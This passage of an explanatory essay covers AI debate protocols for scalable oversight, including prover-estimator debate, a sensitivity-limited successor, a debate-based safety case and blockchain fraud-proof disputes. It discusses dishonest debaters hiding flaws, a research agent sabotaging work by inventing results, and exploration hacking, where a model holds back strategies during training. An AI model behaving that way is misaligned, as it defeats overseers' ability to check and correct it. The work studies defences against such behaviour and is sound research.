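A second round doesn't help her. She splits the subclaim into five smaller claims, and Bob says there is an 80 per cent chance that they are all true and a 20 per cent chance that one is false. Each is therefore 4 per cent likely to be false. If Alice picks one and calls Bob's figure of 96 per cent too low, her average gain is:

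0.96 × 0.04 − 0.04 × 0.96 = 0

Alice could have earned 1 point by admitting at the start that the claim was false. Under the single-path rule, Bob would have had to find one false statement among 25. Here Alice chooses the statement, and she is no better at choosing than Bob is.

That last condition is essential because if Alice knew where the flaw was, she could follow a true subclaim down to the human, call Bob's 96 per cent too low and gain 5 points every time. A reader raised this case in the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). Irving replied that the two debaters need similar models and the same rules of thumb, and that Bob might also need to see Alice's reasoning. If Alice is a stronger model, she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

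### What makes an argument stable

In the example with the true claim, Bob could shrink his error by at most a factor of four at each split. The stability parameter, ρ, measures how much room an argument gives him to do this. Suppose Bob's estimate for each subclaim differs from the correct answer by at most ε. An argument has stability parameter ρ if his estimates can then be wrong about the conclusion with a probability of at most ρ × ε:

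chance of a wrong conclusion ≤ ρ × largest error in any subclaim

This has to hold however Bob combines his errors. Suppose Alice has five separate proofs of a theorem, any one of which would be enough to establish it. Bob can say that either all the proofs work or all of them fail, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of failing. He then gives the theorem a 90 per cent probability, so his doubt about it is no greater than his doubt about each proof, and ρ is 1.

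A conclusion that needs all *q* of its subclaims is much less stable. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He is then wrong by only 1/*q* about each subclaim but completely wrong about the conclusion, so ρ must be at least *q*. It can't be larger than *q*, because the chance that at least one subclaim is false is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Li and colleagues call this measure fractional block sensitivity.

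An honest Alice can score less than she should if her argument is not stable enough for the stakes. Suppose the stakes still quadruple, but each conclusion needs ten subclaims. Bob again gives her true claim a probability of 20 per cent. He can now reduce his error from 0.8 to 0.08 and then to 0.008, so he loses only 0.008 × 64, or about 0.5 points, when the human judges. Alice ends with 0.7 points instead of the 1 point she would have received if Bob had been honest, so Bob gains by lying. Each additional split would cut his final penalty by a further 60 per cent.

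### The main theorem

The theorem compares Alice's average score when she is honest with the most she can score when she isn't. Let *A(x)* be her answer to question *x*, *L(x)* the correct answer, *V* her total score and *d* the number of splits. The formulas scale scores so that the last round is worth 1 point, which makes the first estimate worth 1/ρ^(d+1) points.

Completeness says that an honest Alice can guarantee herself at least the value of the first estimate:

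E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

This holds whatever Bob does, even if he has unlimited computing power. But Alice must know the correct answer to every subclaim she uses, and her argument must have a stability parameter of at most ρ at every split. The theorem still holds if these conditions fail on a small share of questions.

Soundness says that for any strategy Alice might use, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average score across the questions to:

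E[V] < Pr[A(x) = L(x)]/ρ^(d+1) + η

Here η is a small margin that Bob can reduce by using more computing power. If Alice answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, she can earn at most about 90 per cent of the honest score.

Soundness doesn't require Alice's argument to be stable or its subclaims to be answerable. The limit on a dishonest Alice's score applies even if she splits her claim in the most confusing way possible. Stability is needed only for an honest Alice to win. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as necessary for the protocol to be useful but not for it to be safe.

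Together, the two results limit the error rate after training. Suppose each of the two completeness conditions fails on 1 per cent of questions, η is 1 per cent of the honest score, and each debater's score falls short of the best it could achieve by at most 1 per cent of the honest score. Then, by the argument in the proof, Alice answers at most about 5 per cent of questions wrongly.

### Building the estimator from the prover

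Bob may be unable to tell which subclaims are true, so the proof only requires him to produce probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the correct answers. This property, called indistinguishability, means that no test Alice can run with little computation would give noticeably different results, on average, if the computer drew answers from Bob's probabilities instead of using the true ones.

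The construction starts by making every combination of answers equally likely, then corrects the probabilities wherever Alice could exploit them. Suppose Alice reviews many programs, each with one bug hidden among five functions, and Bob currently gives each function a 20 per cent chance of containing it. Alice has noticed that the longest function contains the bug half the time, so she can pursue that function, claim that Bob is too confident it is correct, and gain an average of 0.3 of the stake. The correction raises the longest function's chance of being faulty to 50 per cent and lowers the others to 12.5 per cent each, which removes her advantage.

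The corrections continue until none of Alice's tests gives her more than a tiny advantage. They follow online gradient descent, a standard method with a known limit on how many corrections it needs. Bob's finished strategy is a record of these corrections, and using it means running Alice's strategy many times. The compute Bob needs therefore depends on how much compute Alice's strategy needs, even if the subclaims would take far longer to solve.

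However, nobody could carry out this construction for the problems that matter, because choosing each correction requires the true answers, which may take exponential work to find. The proof shows that a computationally feasible Bob exists, but training would have to find him some other way. In the discussion of the 2025 post, Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute raised the possibility that proving only that such a Bob exists is too weak to matter in practice.

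The cost also rises very quickly with the number of subclaims in each split. With *q* subclaims there are 2^*q* combinations of true and false answers, and Bob needs a probability for every combination. The bound on his cost includes a factor of 2^(3*q*):

| Subclaims in each split | Value of 2^(3*q*) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 32,768 |
| 10 | about 1 billion |
| 20 | about 10^18 |

Alice therefore has to use small splits, and a large argument needs many levels.

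Stability also affects whether the protocol takes less work than writing out the whole argument. A complete tree has *q*^*d* statements at the bottom. Keeping η well below the honest score requires Bob's computation to grow in proportion to ρ^(2*d*). By this bound, the protocol saves work only if ρ² is smaller than *q* and the tree is deep enough to make up for the factor of 2^(3*q*). When a conclusion needs all its subclaims, ρ equals *q*, so the protocol saves no work and doubly-efficient debate would take less computation.

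### What the correction changed

The first version used conditional probabilities. Bob estimated the probabilities of the subclaims in order, and each estimate could depend on the answers the computer had drawn for earlier subclaims. The first version also defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities.

The five-subclaim example shows how this can go wrong. Bob believes that exactly one subclaim is false. Suppose the computer draws "false" for the first. Bob must now give the second a 100 per cent conditional probability of being true. But the draw was random and does not show where the real flaw is, so the second subclaim is still false one time in five. Alice can pursue it, say that Bob's estimate is too high, and gain an average of 0.2 of the stake.

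Bob could instead keep giving each subclaim a 1/5 chance of being false, whatever the computer has drawn. But then all five draws would come out true about a third of the time, even though he said the original claim was certainly false. Alice could profit from that contradiction.

The corrected version carries over each subclaim's overall probability, which in this example is 80 per cent whatever the computer draws. Bob can still say that exactly one subclaim is false, so his estimates are consistent and Alice has no contradiction to exploit.

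Combining evidence also achieves less under the corrected definition of stability. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving described a stable argument as one in which 90 per cent confidence in each subclaim might justify 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion. That is reasonable if the subclaims fail independently, but Bob can claim that they all fail together. Under the corrected definition, any argument that depends on its subclaims has a ρ of at least 1, so extra evidence can at best stop Bob's doubts from growing.

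### An average over many questions

The guarantee holds on average, so a single debate can be very misleading. In the two-round example with the hidden flaw, the human's judgment is worth 125 points. If Alice calls Bob's last estimate too low, she gains 5 points in 96 per cent of debates and loses 120 in the rest. She is lying every time, but she usually finishes with more than the 1 point she would have earned by being honest.

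This makes training harder, though the theorem still holds because training depends on average rewards. Her scores have a standard deviation of about 24 points, so developers would need roughly 2,400 debates to detect a one-point difference with reasonable confidence. The problem gets worse in deeper debates, because the last stake keeps growing while the honest score stays at 1 point.

The theorem also relies on a weaker kind of equilibrium than earlier protocols did, a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Here Alice goes first, and Bob's best probabilities depend on how she argues. If Bob has learned that she tends to hide bugs in the longest function, and she starts hiding them in the shortest, she can exploit his old estimates. Developers would therefore have to update Bob several times for each update to Alice. Li and colleagues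 consider this a much weaker guarantee than one where each debater has a single honest strategy that works against any opponent, and they expect it to be less stable in training.

### True claims without stable arguments

Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. She had always seen them as a problem for completeness, and she thought the protocol didn't solve the original examples. A proof in which every step has to be correct is unstable even if a competent debater would quickly notice a mistake in it. Barnes hoped for a protocol that could distinguish such proofs from arguments whose flaws nobody would notice.

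She also suggested, more optimistically, that it may be hard to construct obfuscated arguments for most false claims, and that there may usually be a short, stable argument for anything a debater knows. But there are probably exceptions. A model that has learned to translate a language without seeing paired examples may know what a sentence means without being able to give such an argument for its translation.

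Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed independent evidence as the main way to make arguments stable. If enough separate pieces of evidence support each human judgment, taking the majority view can protect the conclusion from a few errors. But someone has to decide whether the evidence is independent. Five medical studies that seem to support a treatment separately may all have used the same faulty measuring device, and the judge's opinion of each study wouldn't reveal this.

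For some questions, it isn't clear what would count as independent evidence. Pfau proposed testing debaters on whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when the debaters can see the proof and the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater would have to explain why an author would naturally choose a particular proof.

Systematic human mistakes cause a different failure. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, imagined judges who always believe claims that sound positive. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with five positive-sounding subclaims, at least one of which is false. If Bob correctly rejects the conclusion, he has to give at least one subclaim a 20 per cent chance of being false. Alice pursues that one, the judge accepts it, and Bob loses. If Bob instead predicts the judge's mistakes and says all five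 are true, he loses because he contradicts his first estimate. Irving agreed that biased judges are a serious problem and hoped that other protocols could handle some kinds of bias.

### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained copies of a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters to play Alice and Bob. Stronger commercial models replaced the human judge. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The researchers updated Bob after every round of training and Alice after every fifth.

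Neither model learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and his probabilities didn't reliably become better calibrated. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour hardly changed. Runs with models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters had similar problems. The largest run took four days to complete 120 rounds of training.

In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob's estimates stayed close to 50 per cent. Guan and Hou interpret their results as a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can teach. They may be right, but the models could barely play the game, so the results could instead be due to a lack of ability. The debates were also shallow, and the researchers didn't measure whether Alice hid flaws. The experiment is therefore good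 evidence that the protocol is hard to implement with small models, but weak evidence about whether it stops obfuscated arguments.

Bob also had help in training from a stronger model, which gave verdicts on individual subclaims. Where the protocol would be most useful, nobody could supply those verdicts, and Bob would have to learn mainly from his debate scores.

### What a safety case would need

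A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and is then reset. The main danger they consider is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by inventing results.

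Their argument has four parts. Training must teach the agent to play the debate game well, playing well must mean giving mostly correct answers, continued training must keep the error rate low during use, and a small number of errors must not cause a disaster. They wrote the sketch with prover-estimator debate in mind, before the protocol's designers had published it.

An average guarantee is enough for this purpose. Suppose the agent takes 500 actions between resets, 1 per cent of them are wrong, and successful sabotage would take 20 wrong actions. The agent would make five errors on average, well short of 20. The sketch conservatively assumes that every error could be as harmful as possible, but the argument still fails where one or two wrong actions could cause a disaster.

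The debate protocol has to make honesty the best strategy for debaters with realistic computing power. Buhl and colleagues ask for a proof that Bob needs only a polynomial factor more computation than Alice. The corrected theorem comes close to this if *q* stays small, but it doesn't give a practical way to find Bob's strategy.

The developer would also need a proof that the short debate gives nearly the same answers as a full one, in which the debaters expand every argument and a human judges every branch. A near match is enough only if small changes in probability don't alter those answers, so the questions must have stable arguments. Buhl and colleagues didn't know how to support that assumption and left the space for its evidence blank. They expected the protocol to return no answer to an unstable question. This would be safe, but the agent would be of little use if most research questions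 were unstable.

Even the full debate might reach false conclusions. Alice could use a word in different senses in two subclaims, and a human who sees only one subclaim wouldn't notice. Cross-examination was designed to catch this trick, but prover-estimator debate has no equivalent. Buhl and colleagues hoped researchers could combine the two.

The largest gap they identified is that a model might deliberately avoid trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. If Bob held back objections that could have beaten Alice, her high score would be misleading. One test they suggest is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. A sharp fall in her score would show that Bob had not been playing as well as he could, but a steady score is reassuring only if Bob isn't still holding back.

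## A debate protocol that rejects arguments a small error can overturn

Prover-estimator debate requires Bob to produce probabilities that Alice can't exploit, and nobody has a practical way to find them for hard questions. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Bob calculates how easily errors in Alice's subclaims could overturn her conclusion, rather than estimating whether the subclaims are true. He then either rejects the argument as too delicate or picks one subclaim at random to examine.

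### A majority of 99 papers

Suppose a statistical assumption is justified if most of the 99 published papers on it support it. Alice says that 66 do, and names them. If the majority is really against her, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so she must have misreported at least 17 of the 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random, and the chance that it exposes a lie is at least:

17/66 ≈ 26%

Bob doesn't need to know which papers Alice misreported, because ten independent random picks would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. He can ignore the other 33 papers, because a mistake there would only mean that she had understated her case.

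Now suppose she names only 50 papers. A single false report would turn the majority against her, and Bob would have only a 2 per cent chance of finding it by checking one paper at random. He would have to check all 50. Under the protocol, he can instead object that the argument is too sensitive to error, and Alice loses even if all 50 papers do support her.

Alice begins by answering the main question. Each round then has three steps:

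1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. She loses if these answers don't support what she has already said about the current claim.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the answers. She loses if the result is above an agreed limit, ρ.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and it becomes the current claim.

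After *d* rounds, a human judges the last subclaim, and Alice wins if the human agrees with her answer.

Everyone agrees beforehand on how subclaims combine, for example by majority vote. Someone still has to check that a split is valid, for example that a majority of papers would justify the assumption. Li and colleagues assume people can do this easily, and they let the rules reject splits that are correct but hard to verify.

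### Calculating the sensitivity

The measure Bob uses, fractional block sensitivity, comes from research on how much of its input an algorithm has to read. A block is a set of subclaims, and it is sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. When she names 66 papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block.

Two linear programs define the measure. (A linear program finds the largest or smallest possible total under a set of linear limits.) The first gives each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*:

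maximise Σ w(B), where w(B) ≥ 0 and the blocks containing any one subclaim have a total weight of at most 1

If every weight had to be 0 or 1, the answer would be the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap. That number is 3, because three blocks of 17 papers fit into 66, with 15 left over. Fractional weights make use of the leftover papers and raise the answer to 66/17, or about 3.88.

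The second program gives each subclaim *i* a weight *t*:

minimise Σ t(i), where t(i) ≥ 0 and the subclaims in every sensitive block have a total weight of at least 1

Here each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17 and the others get zero, so the total is again 66/17. The two programs always give the same total, by a standard theorem called strong duality, and this total is the fractional block sensitivity. Bob uses the second set of weights to draw a subclaim:

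p(i) = t(i) / Σ t(j)

For the 66 papers, this means choosing each with equal probability, but some arguments need unequal probabilities. Suppose a conclusion requires that an instrument worked and that at least two of three experiments succeeded, and Alice says all four subclaims are true. Reversing the answer about the instrument, or any two of the answers about the experiments, overturns the conclusion. The instrument gets a weight of 1 and each experiment gets ½, for a total of 2.5. Bob therefore examines the instrument 40 per cent of the time and each experiment 20 per cent of the time. Whether the instrument failed or two experiments did, he has a 40 per cent chance of drawing a false subclaim. If he chose evenly among the four, he would find a faulty instrument only 25 per cent of the time.

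The first program lets Bob prove an objection. When Alice names 50 papers, each one is a sensitive block by itself, so Bob can give each a weight of 1 and show that the sensitivity is at least 50. A dishonest Bob can't invent such a proof against an argument that is within the limit.

The calculation can be difficult, however, because an argument with *q* subclaims can have up to 2^*q* − 1 sensitive blocks. Majority votes are easy to analyse because the supporting papers are interchangeable, but a complicated rule for combining 99 answers might be impossible to analyse in practice. The protocol therefore suits simple rules or small numbers of subclaims.

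### The chance of catching a false claim

Suppose the current claim is false but Alice's answers support it. At least one of those answers must be wrong. Correcting all the wrong ones would reverse her conclusion, so together they form a sensitive block. The weights in that block add up to at least 1, and all the weights add up to at most ρ, so Bob draws a wrong answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend another false claim, and the same reasoning applies to the next round. After *d* rounds:

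P(Alice loses) ≥ 1/ρ^d

With a limit of 4 and three rounds, Bob catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/64. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject her answer after a single loss. By running the debate 293 times, the judge can catch a false claim at least 99 per cent of the time.

If each claim has 99 subclaims, the complete tree has 99³ = 970,299 statements at the bottom. The judge needs only 293 human judgments. Alice saves less work, because she has to answer 297 subclaims in each debate, or up to about 87,000 in total.

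The limit is a compromise between allowing delicate arguments and keeping the number of debates low:

| Limit ρ | Fewest supporting papers Alice can name out of 99 | Three-round debates needed to catch a false claim 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 35 |
| 4 | 66 | 293 |
| 10 | 55 | 4,603 |
| 50 | 50 | about 576,000 |

### What improves on prover-estimator debate

The new guarantee holds for each question, not only on average. This matters if an AI system answers nearly everything honestly and lies only on the few questions where a lie would be useful.

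Bob's strategy is also much easier to find. The earlier proof takes exponential time to construct Bob, and *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, describes this as probably necessary. In the new protocol, he follows a fixed calculation that depends only on the argument he is given, so developers don't have to keep retraining him as Alice's behaviour changes.

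Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that it is the best choice whatever the other side does. This is true for Alice because she always wins if she is honest and her argument is within the limit. It is true for Bob only in a looser sense, because in a single debate he would do better to go straight to a flaw he had noticed than to draw at random. Letting him do so wouldn't hurt an honest Alice, who can win on every branch, but the guarantee doesn't depend on Bob noticing a flaw.

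Li and colleagues haven't trained any models to test whether the protocol makes training more stable. The difference in reward between an honest and a dishonest Alice may be small, because an honest Alice wins every three-round debate but a dishonest one might win 98.4 per cent of them.

Honest mistakes cause a related problem. Suppose an honest Alice loses 1 per cent of debates because she or the human misjudged a subclaim. If the judge rejects her answer after one loss in 293 debates, she will fail about 95 per cent of the time. The judge could allow a few losses, but it takes thousands of debates to distinguish a loss rate of 1 per cent from 1.6 per cent. In a one-round debate, a false claim loses at least a quarter of the time, which is easy to distinguish from 1 per cent. The protocol can therefore tolerate many more honest mistakes when the argument tree is shallow.

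Honesty may also stop being the best strategy when the true argument's sensitivity is above the limit. Suppose 60 of the 99 papers support Alice. Her conclusion is right, but the sensitivity is 60/11, or about 5.5, so she loses if she reports the papers honestly. If she falsely claims six more, she passes the check, and in a one-round debate Bob catches her only 9 per cent of the time. Ten repetitions would raise that to 61 per cent. Unless the debate is repeated often enough, training could teach her to exaggerate the evidence for true conclusions.

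### Why other protocols can't do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can check such an argument with far fewer human judgments. To make the checker as strong as possible, they combine an honest Bob with the judge and let the pair see the whole tree and question Alice freely. The checker can ask for *m* human judgments, choosing each after seeing the last.

The 66 papers show why this isn't enough to escape the problem. If the checker asks about only one paper, there must be some group of 17 that it asks about with a probability of at most 17/66. Now imagine a second situation in which the human would reject exactly those 17 papers. Alice's conclusion is now false, but the checker sees no difference unless it happens to ask about one of them. The same argument works at each level of the tree. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that must be right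 with probability 1 − ε in both situations needs:

m ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

For a sensitivity of 4, three levels and 99 per cent reliability, that is at least 63 judgments. The protocol uses 293, less than five times as many.

The lower bound is compatible with the finding by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that a judge can settle enormous debates by reading very little, because it counts the judgments Bob has to look up as well as those the judge requests. In their setting, the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob already knows where the flaw is. Doubly-efficient debate likewise requires asking a human only one question, but Bob first has to work through the entire argument.

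The bound assumes that human judgment is a black box, which the checker can query but not inspect. Some well-known interactive proofs avoid the bound by rewriting a computation as algebra. Doing that here would require something like reading the program behind a person's judgment, which Li and colleagues consider implausible. The polynomial method of Chen and colleagues avoids the bound by assuming that the judgments have a mathematical structure.

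The proof also requires every question at the bottom of the tree to be different. If all 99 subclaims depended on the same question, one answer would settle them all. Real judgments often overlap, though less completely. If 20 papers use data from one laboratory, discovering that the data are false would discredit all 20, and a protocol that accounted for the connection might need fewer checks.

A protocol might also get past the bound by exploiting Alice's computational limits, because the proof allows her any strategy, however much computation it needs. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could benefit from Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

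### Arguments that need every step

If Alice presents a proof as 1,000 steps that must all be correct, its sensitivity is 1,000, and she loses if the sensitivity limit is any lower. She can avoid this by dividing the proof into four parts, each part into four more, and so on for five levels. Each split then has a sensitivity of only 4, but the guaranteed chance of catching a false proof is 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, which is no better than checking random steps.

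In the discussion of the 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes described this as a trade-off between stability and size. She wrote that what matters is how quickly exploring the tree produces evidence about which debater is dishonest. A delicate argument is acceptable if it is very small, because a few checks will cover it, but not if it is very large.

The rule also makes one side of some questions much harder to defend than the other. Suppose Alice reviews a program with 1,000 functions. If she says that function 312 has a bug and the others don't, only her answer about function 312 has to be right for the program to contain a bug, so the sensitivity is 1. If she says that none of the functions has a bug, the sensitivity is 1,000. She can easily defend a report of a bug but not a true report that the program is clean. Many conclusions that developers would want from AI oversight are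 of the second type, such as that a piece of code contains no sabotage.

Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural when the subclaims depend on imprecise human judgments. If reviewers misread one paper in fifty, a count of 50 to 49 is poor evidence of which side has the majority. This argument is persuasive for literature reviews but weaker for mathematics, where a competent reader can be nearly certain of each step.

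According to UK AISI, most practical computations have at least one step where a mistake could ruin everything that follows. For example, Alice may have to interpret a vague question before she gathers any evidence, and if she misreads it, even a perfect review is useless. One such step adds 1 to an argument's sensitivity, which doesn't always exclude it. The sensitivity of the argument from 66 papers would rise from 3.88 to 4.88, so it would fail, but an argument from 74 papers would still pass. UK AISI also suggests that accidental mistakes may do less damage than deliberate ones. If researchers could prove this, a protocol designed to prevent deliberate deception might be able to accept less stable arguments.

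Asking several people each question can make some arguments less sensitive to small errors, but UK AISI warns that human biases are similar across judges and persist over time. In the discussion with Barnes, Irving mentioned a mathematical alternative, which is to rewrite the problem in algebraic form. This can always produce plenty of independent evidence, but Alice must also know the answers to the rewritten subclaims, and often she won't.

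### Machine-checked proofs

For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest making debaters write their proofs in Lean and using debate only for claims that need human judgment. Lean checks every step automatically, so people don't have to judge each step of a 1,000-step proof.

Formal proof would work well for the dispute over RSA-2048. The honest side could use a theorem about primes and a short calculation to write a Lean proof that the number isn't prime, while the dishonest side couldn't produce a valid proof that it is prime, however it divided up the possible factors.

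However, Lean can't determine whether the formal statement means what the debaters think it means. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, reaches a maximum. One plausible translation into Lean omits the requirement that the set be nonempty, which makes it false because a function on an empty set has no maximum. Another is true only because it allows each point to be compared with itself, so Lean would accept a proof that has nothing to do with the original theorem.

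In a pilot study for *The Faithfulness Gap*, 19 per cent of an AI system's translations of graduate-level statements changed the meaning in some way. These changes were accidental, but a dishonest Alice could make them deliberately. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes instructions to a model that describe wrong or meaningless statements as the "#1 failure mode" of automatic translation and tell it to leave a faithful statement unproved if the only alternative is to prove a weaker one. This warning is based on the researchers' experience and doesn't measure how often the failure occurs.

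People therefore still have to check the statement, as *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues, but the computer can check the proof. In Li and colleagues' protocol, this would replace a long chain of essential steps with one essential subclaim, that the translation is faithful. With a limit of 4, Alice could use up to four translated theorems in one split if she needed nothing else. But if each independently had a 19 per cent chance of being wrong, all four would be right only 43 per cent of the time.

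Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that each important question either needs an exact proof or combines many pieces of uncertain evidence. Some arguments fit neither group, such as the argument that a long contract has no unacceptable clause. Lean can't be used to judge the clauses, and the protocol would reject the argument as too sensitive. Doubly-efficient debate could handle it, but only if both debaters have the resources to examine the whole contract.

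## Bonds and deadlines in disputes over blockchain computations

Doubly-efficient debate assumes that both debaters can work through the whole argument. This assumption holds in disputes over blockchain computations, and the designers of these dispute systems have developed detailed defences against flooding.

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain together. Ethereum, one of the largest, can also run programs, but this is slow and expensive because every computer in the network repeats the work. Optimistic rollups run programs elsewhere, then post the claimed results to Ethereum with a compressed record of their transactions. Ethereum accepts the results unless someone disputes them. On Arbitrum One, a rollup developed by Offchain Labs, someone posts a result about once an hour. According to Arbitrum's technical guide, *BoLD*, anyone can have a result confirmed after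 6.4 days if nobody has challenged it. An attacker who got a false result confirmed might steal all the assets that users had moved to Arbitrum. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) put the value of those assets at about $10 billion.

If someone challenges a result, a program on Ethereum referees the dispute. Like the judge in an AI debate, it can't redo all the work, but it can check one step. Each side posts a bond to back its result and loses the bond if the result is false.

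### Finding the wrong step by halving

Suppose Alice and Bob run the same 1,024-step program from the same starting point and get different results. The referee asks each of them for the state of the computer (the contents of its memory) after step 512. If their answers match, they first disagree in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The referee keeps halving the range this way, and after ten questions has found a single step where they agree on the state before it but not after it. The referee then runs that step itself to see who is right.

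The prime-counting debate in the 2018 proposal narrowed a dispute in a similar way. A computer's state can be very large, so the parties send hashes of it, which are short fingerprints that change if any part of the state changes. Doubling the program's length adds only one question. Arbitrum allows disputes over as many as 2^69 steps, which would take 69 halvings.

This method comes from research on refereed delegation, in which a client with little computing power gives the same task to several servers and can find the right answer if at least one is honest. In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) described a prototype for ordinary Windows programs, which they tested on commercial cloud servers and found practical.

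### How an attacker can flood the referee

With more than two parties, Canetti and colleagues' method eliminates at least one wrong answer in each round, so 300 false results could take 300 rounds to eliminate. That may be acceptable if the client chooses the servers. But on an open blockchain, one person can create hundreds of accounts and post a different false result from each.

The honest side might then run out of money for bonds and transaction fees. The attacker might also want only to delay the decision, because users can't withdraw their money until it is made. Deadlines have to be long because an attacker may be able to keep honest parties' moves off Ethereum for a while. Designers therefore give each side about a week in total, called a challenge period, to make its moves. One match can last two challenge periods if both sides use all their time.

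Arbitrum's original rules let each party play only one match at a time. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker with ten accounts could exploit this. One account backs a false result and the other nine back the correct one. The nine play the false claimant first, and each loses on purpose as slowly as possible. The honest parties must wait about 20 challenge periods for the dispute to end. Because of this attack, Arbitrum allowed only a short list of well-known organisations to take part.

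Playing every match at once would remove the delay but multiply the work. An honest party couldn't rely on anyone else who backed the correct result, because that person might be an accomplice of the dishonest parties. Ten honest parties facing ten dishonest ones would therefore need ten bonds and 100 matches.

The solution is to make each party commit to the state after every step, not only the final result. One short hash can cover this history, and the referee rejects any later answer that doesn't match it. An accomplice who has committed to the correct history can't deliberately lose the dispute by giving a false answer partway through. The accomplice can still refuse to answer, but anyone else with the same history can answer instead. Honest parties can therefore work as a team without trusting each other.

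### Eliminating false results in a tournament

*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) uses these commitments to build a knockout tournament. Everyone who commits to the same history joins one team. Each round pairs the teams against each other and eliminates about half of them. With 300 false histories and one correct one, the honest team wins after at most nine matches, because the false histories mostly eliminate each other.

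Nehab and Teixeira, who were affiliated with the rollup developer Cartesi, tested this on a program that calculated electricity bills for 100 households in about 10 billion steps. They ran one honest party against 300 dishonest ones that altered the data at different points. The honest party won, and the tournament took 128 minutes on a single 48-core machine. The test is good evidence that the computation is manageable, but not that a hostile tournament would end quickly, because the dishonest parties didn't stall.

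### Answering every false result at once

BoLD, which replaced Arbitrum's original rules, puts all the competing histories into one contest. Each claim has a timer that runs only while no rival claim contradicts it. When two histories conflict, their supporters split them into halves, and the timer keeps running on any half where they agree. The referee combines these timers and accepts a history once its combined time reaches a full challenge period. An honest party promptly contradicts every false claim, so the false claims' timers barely advance.

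A BoLD dispute ends within about two challenge periods no matter how many false results the attacker posts, but the honest side has to answer all of them. This table uses Alvarez and colleagues' formulas for the simplest version of each protocol, with challenge periods of one week. A tournament with efficient timing takes up to 1 + log₂(1 + *N*) weeks for *N* false results, with the logarithm rounded up.

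| False results | Longest tournament | Honest side's matches | Longest BoLD dispute | False results the honest side must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 weeks | 1 | 2 weeks | 1 |
| 8 | 5 weeks | 4 | 2 weeks | 8 |
| 300 | 10 weeks | 9 | 2 weeks | 300 |
| 1,000 | 11 weeks | 10 | 2 weeks | 1,000 |

One compromise would be to make each match in the tournament a BoLD contest among about 32 histories. Eliminating 1,000 false results would then take two rounds and roughly three weeks, and the honest side would have to deal with about 64 histories.

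Both protocols become more expensive in practice because hashing the state after every step takes too long. The parties instead record the state at wide intervals, then repeat the process within the interval they disagree about. A tournament therefore needs a smaller tournament inside each match. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that eight false claims in each tournament could make a two-level dispute last 16 weeks, and four in each could make a three-level dispute last 27 weeks. They work for Offchain Labs and had to supply their own timing rules because Nehab and Teixeira hadn't specified any. *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm* describes Cartesi's successor protocol, which settles disputes in two to five challenge periods for any realistic number of false results.

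BoLD keeps its two-period limit when a dispute has several levels, but if an attacker makes *N* false claims in every part of an *L*-level dispute, the honest side's computation grows in proportion to *N*^*L*.

### How large the bond should be

A larger bond makes each false result more expensive, but the honest side also has to post one. Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, works out the best compromise for single-level BoLD. Shoup, who helped design BoLD, estimates that answering one false result takes 26 halvings and a final check, which would cost about 1.3 ETH in fees. (ETH is Ethereum's currency.) If the attacker has *T* ETH to spend, the bond is *B* and answering one false result costs *P*, the honest side needs at most:

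C = (T/B) × P + B

Shoup assumes a very rich attacker with 3 million ETH:

| Bond | False results the attacker can afford | Honest side's fees | Honest side's total, with its own bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ETH | 15,000 | 19,500 ETH | 19,700 ETH |
| 2,000 ETH | 1,500 | 1,950 ETH | 3,950 ETH |
| 20,000 ETH | 150 | 195 ETH | 20,195 ETH |

The total is lowest when the bond equals √(*TP*), or about 2,000 ETH. The attacker then has to spend roughly 750 times as much as the honest side. If the designers had set the bond for an attacker with 100 times as much money, the honest side would need only ten times as much. In Dave, the cost of defence grows only with the logarithm of the attacker's budget.

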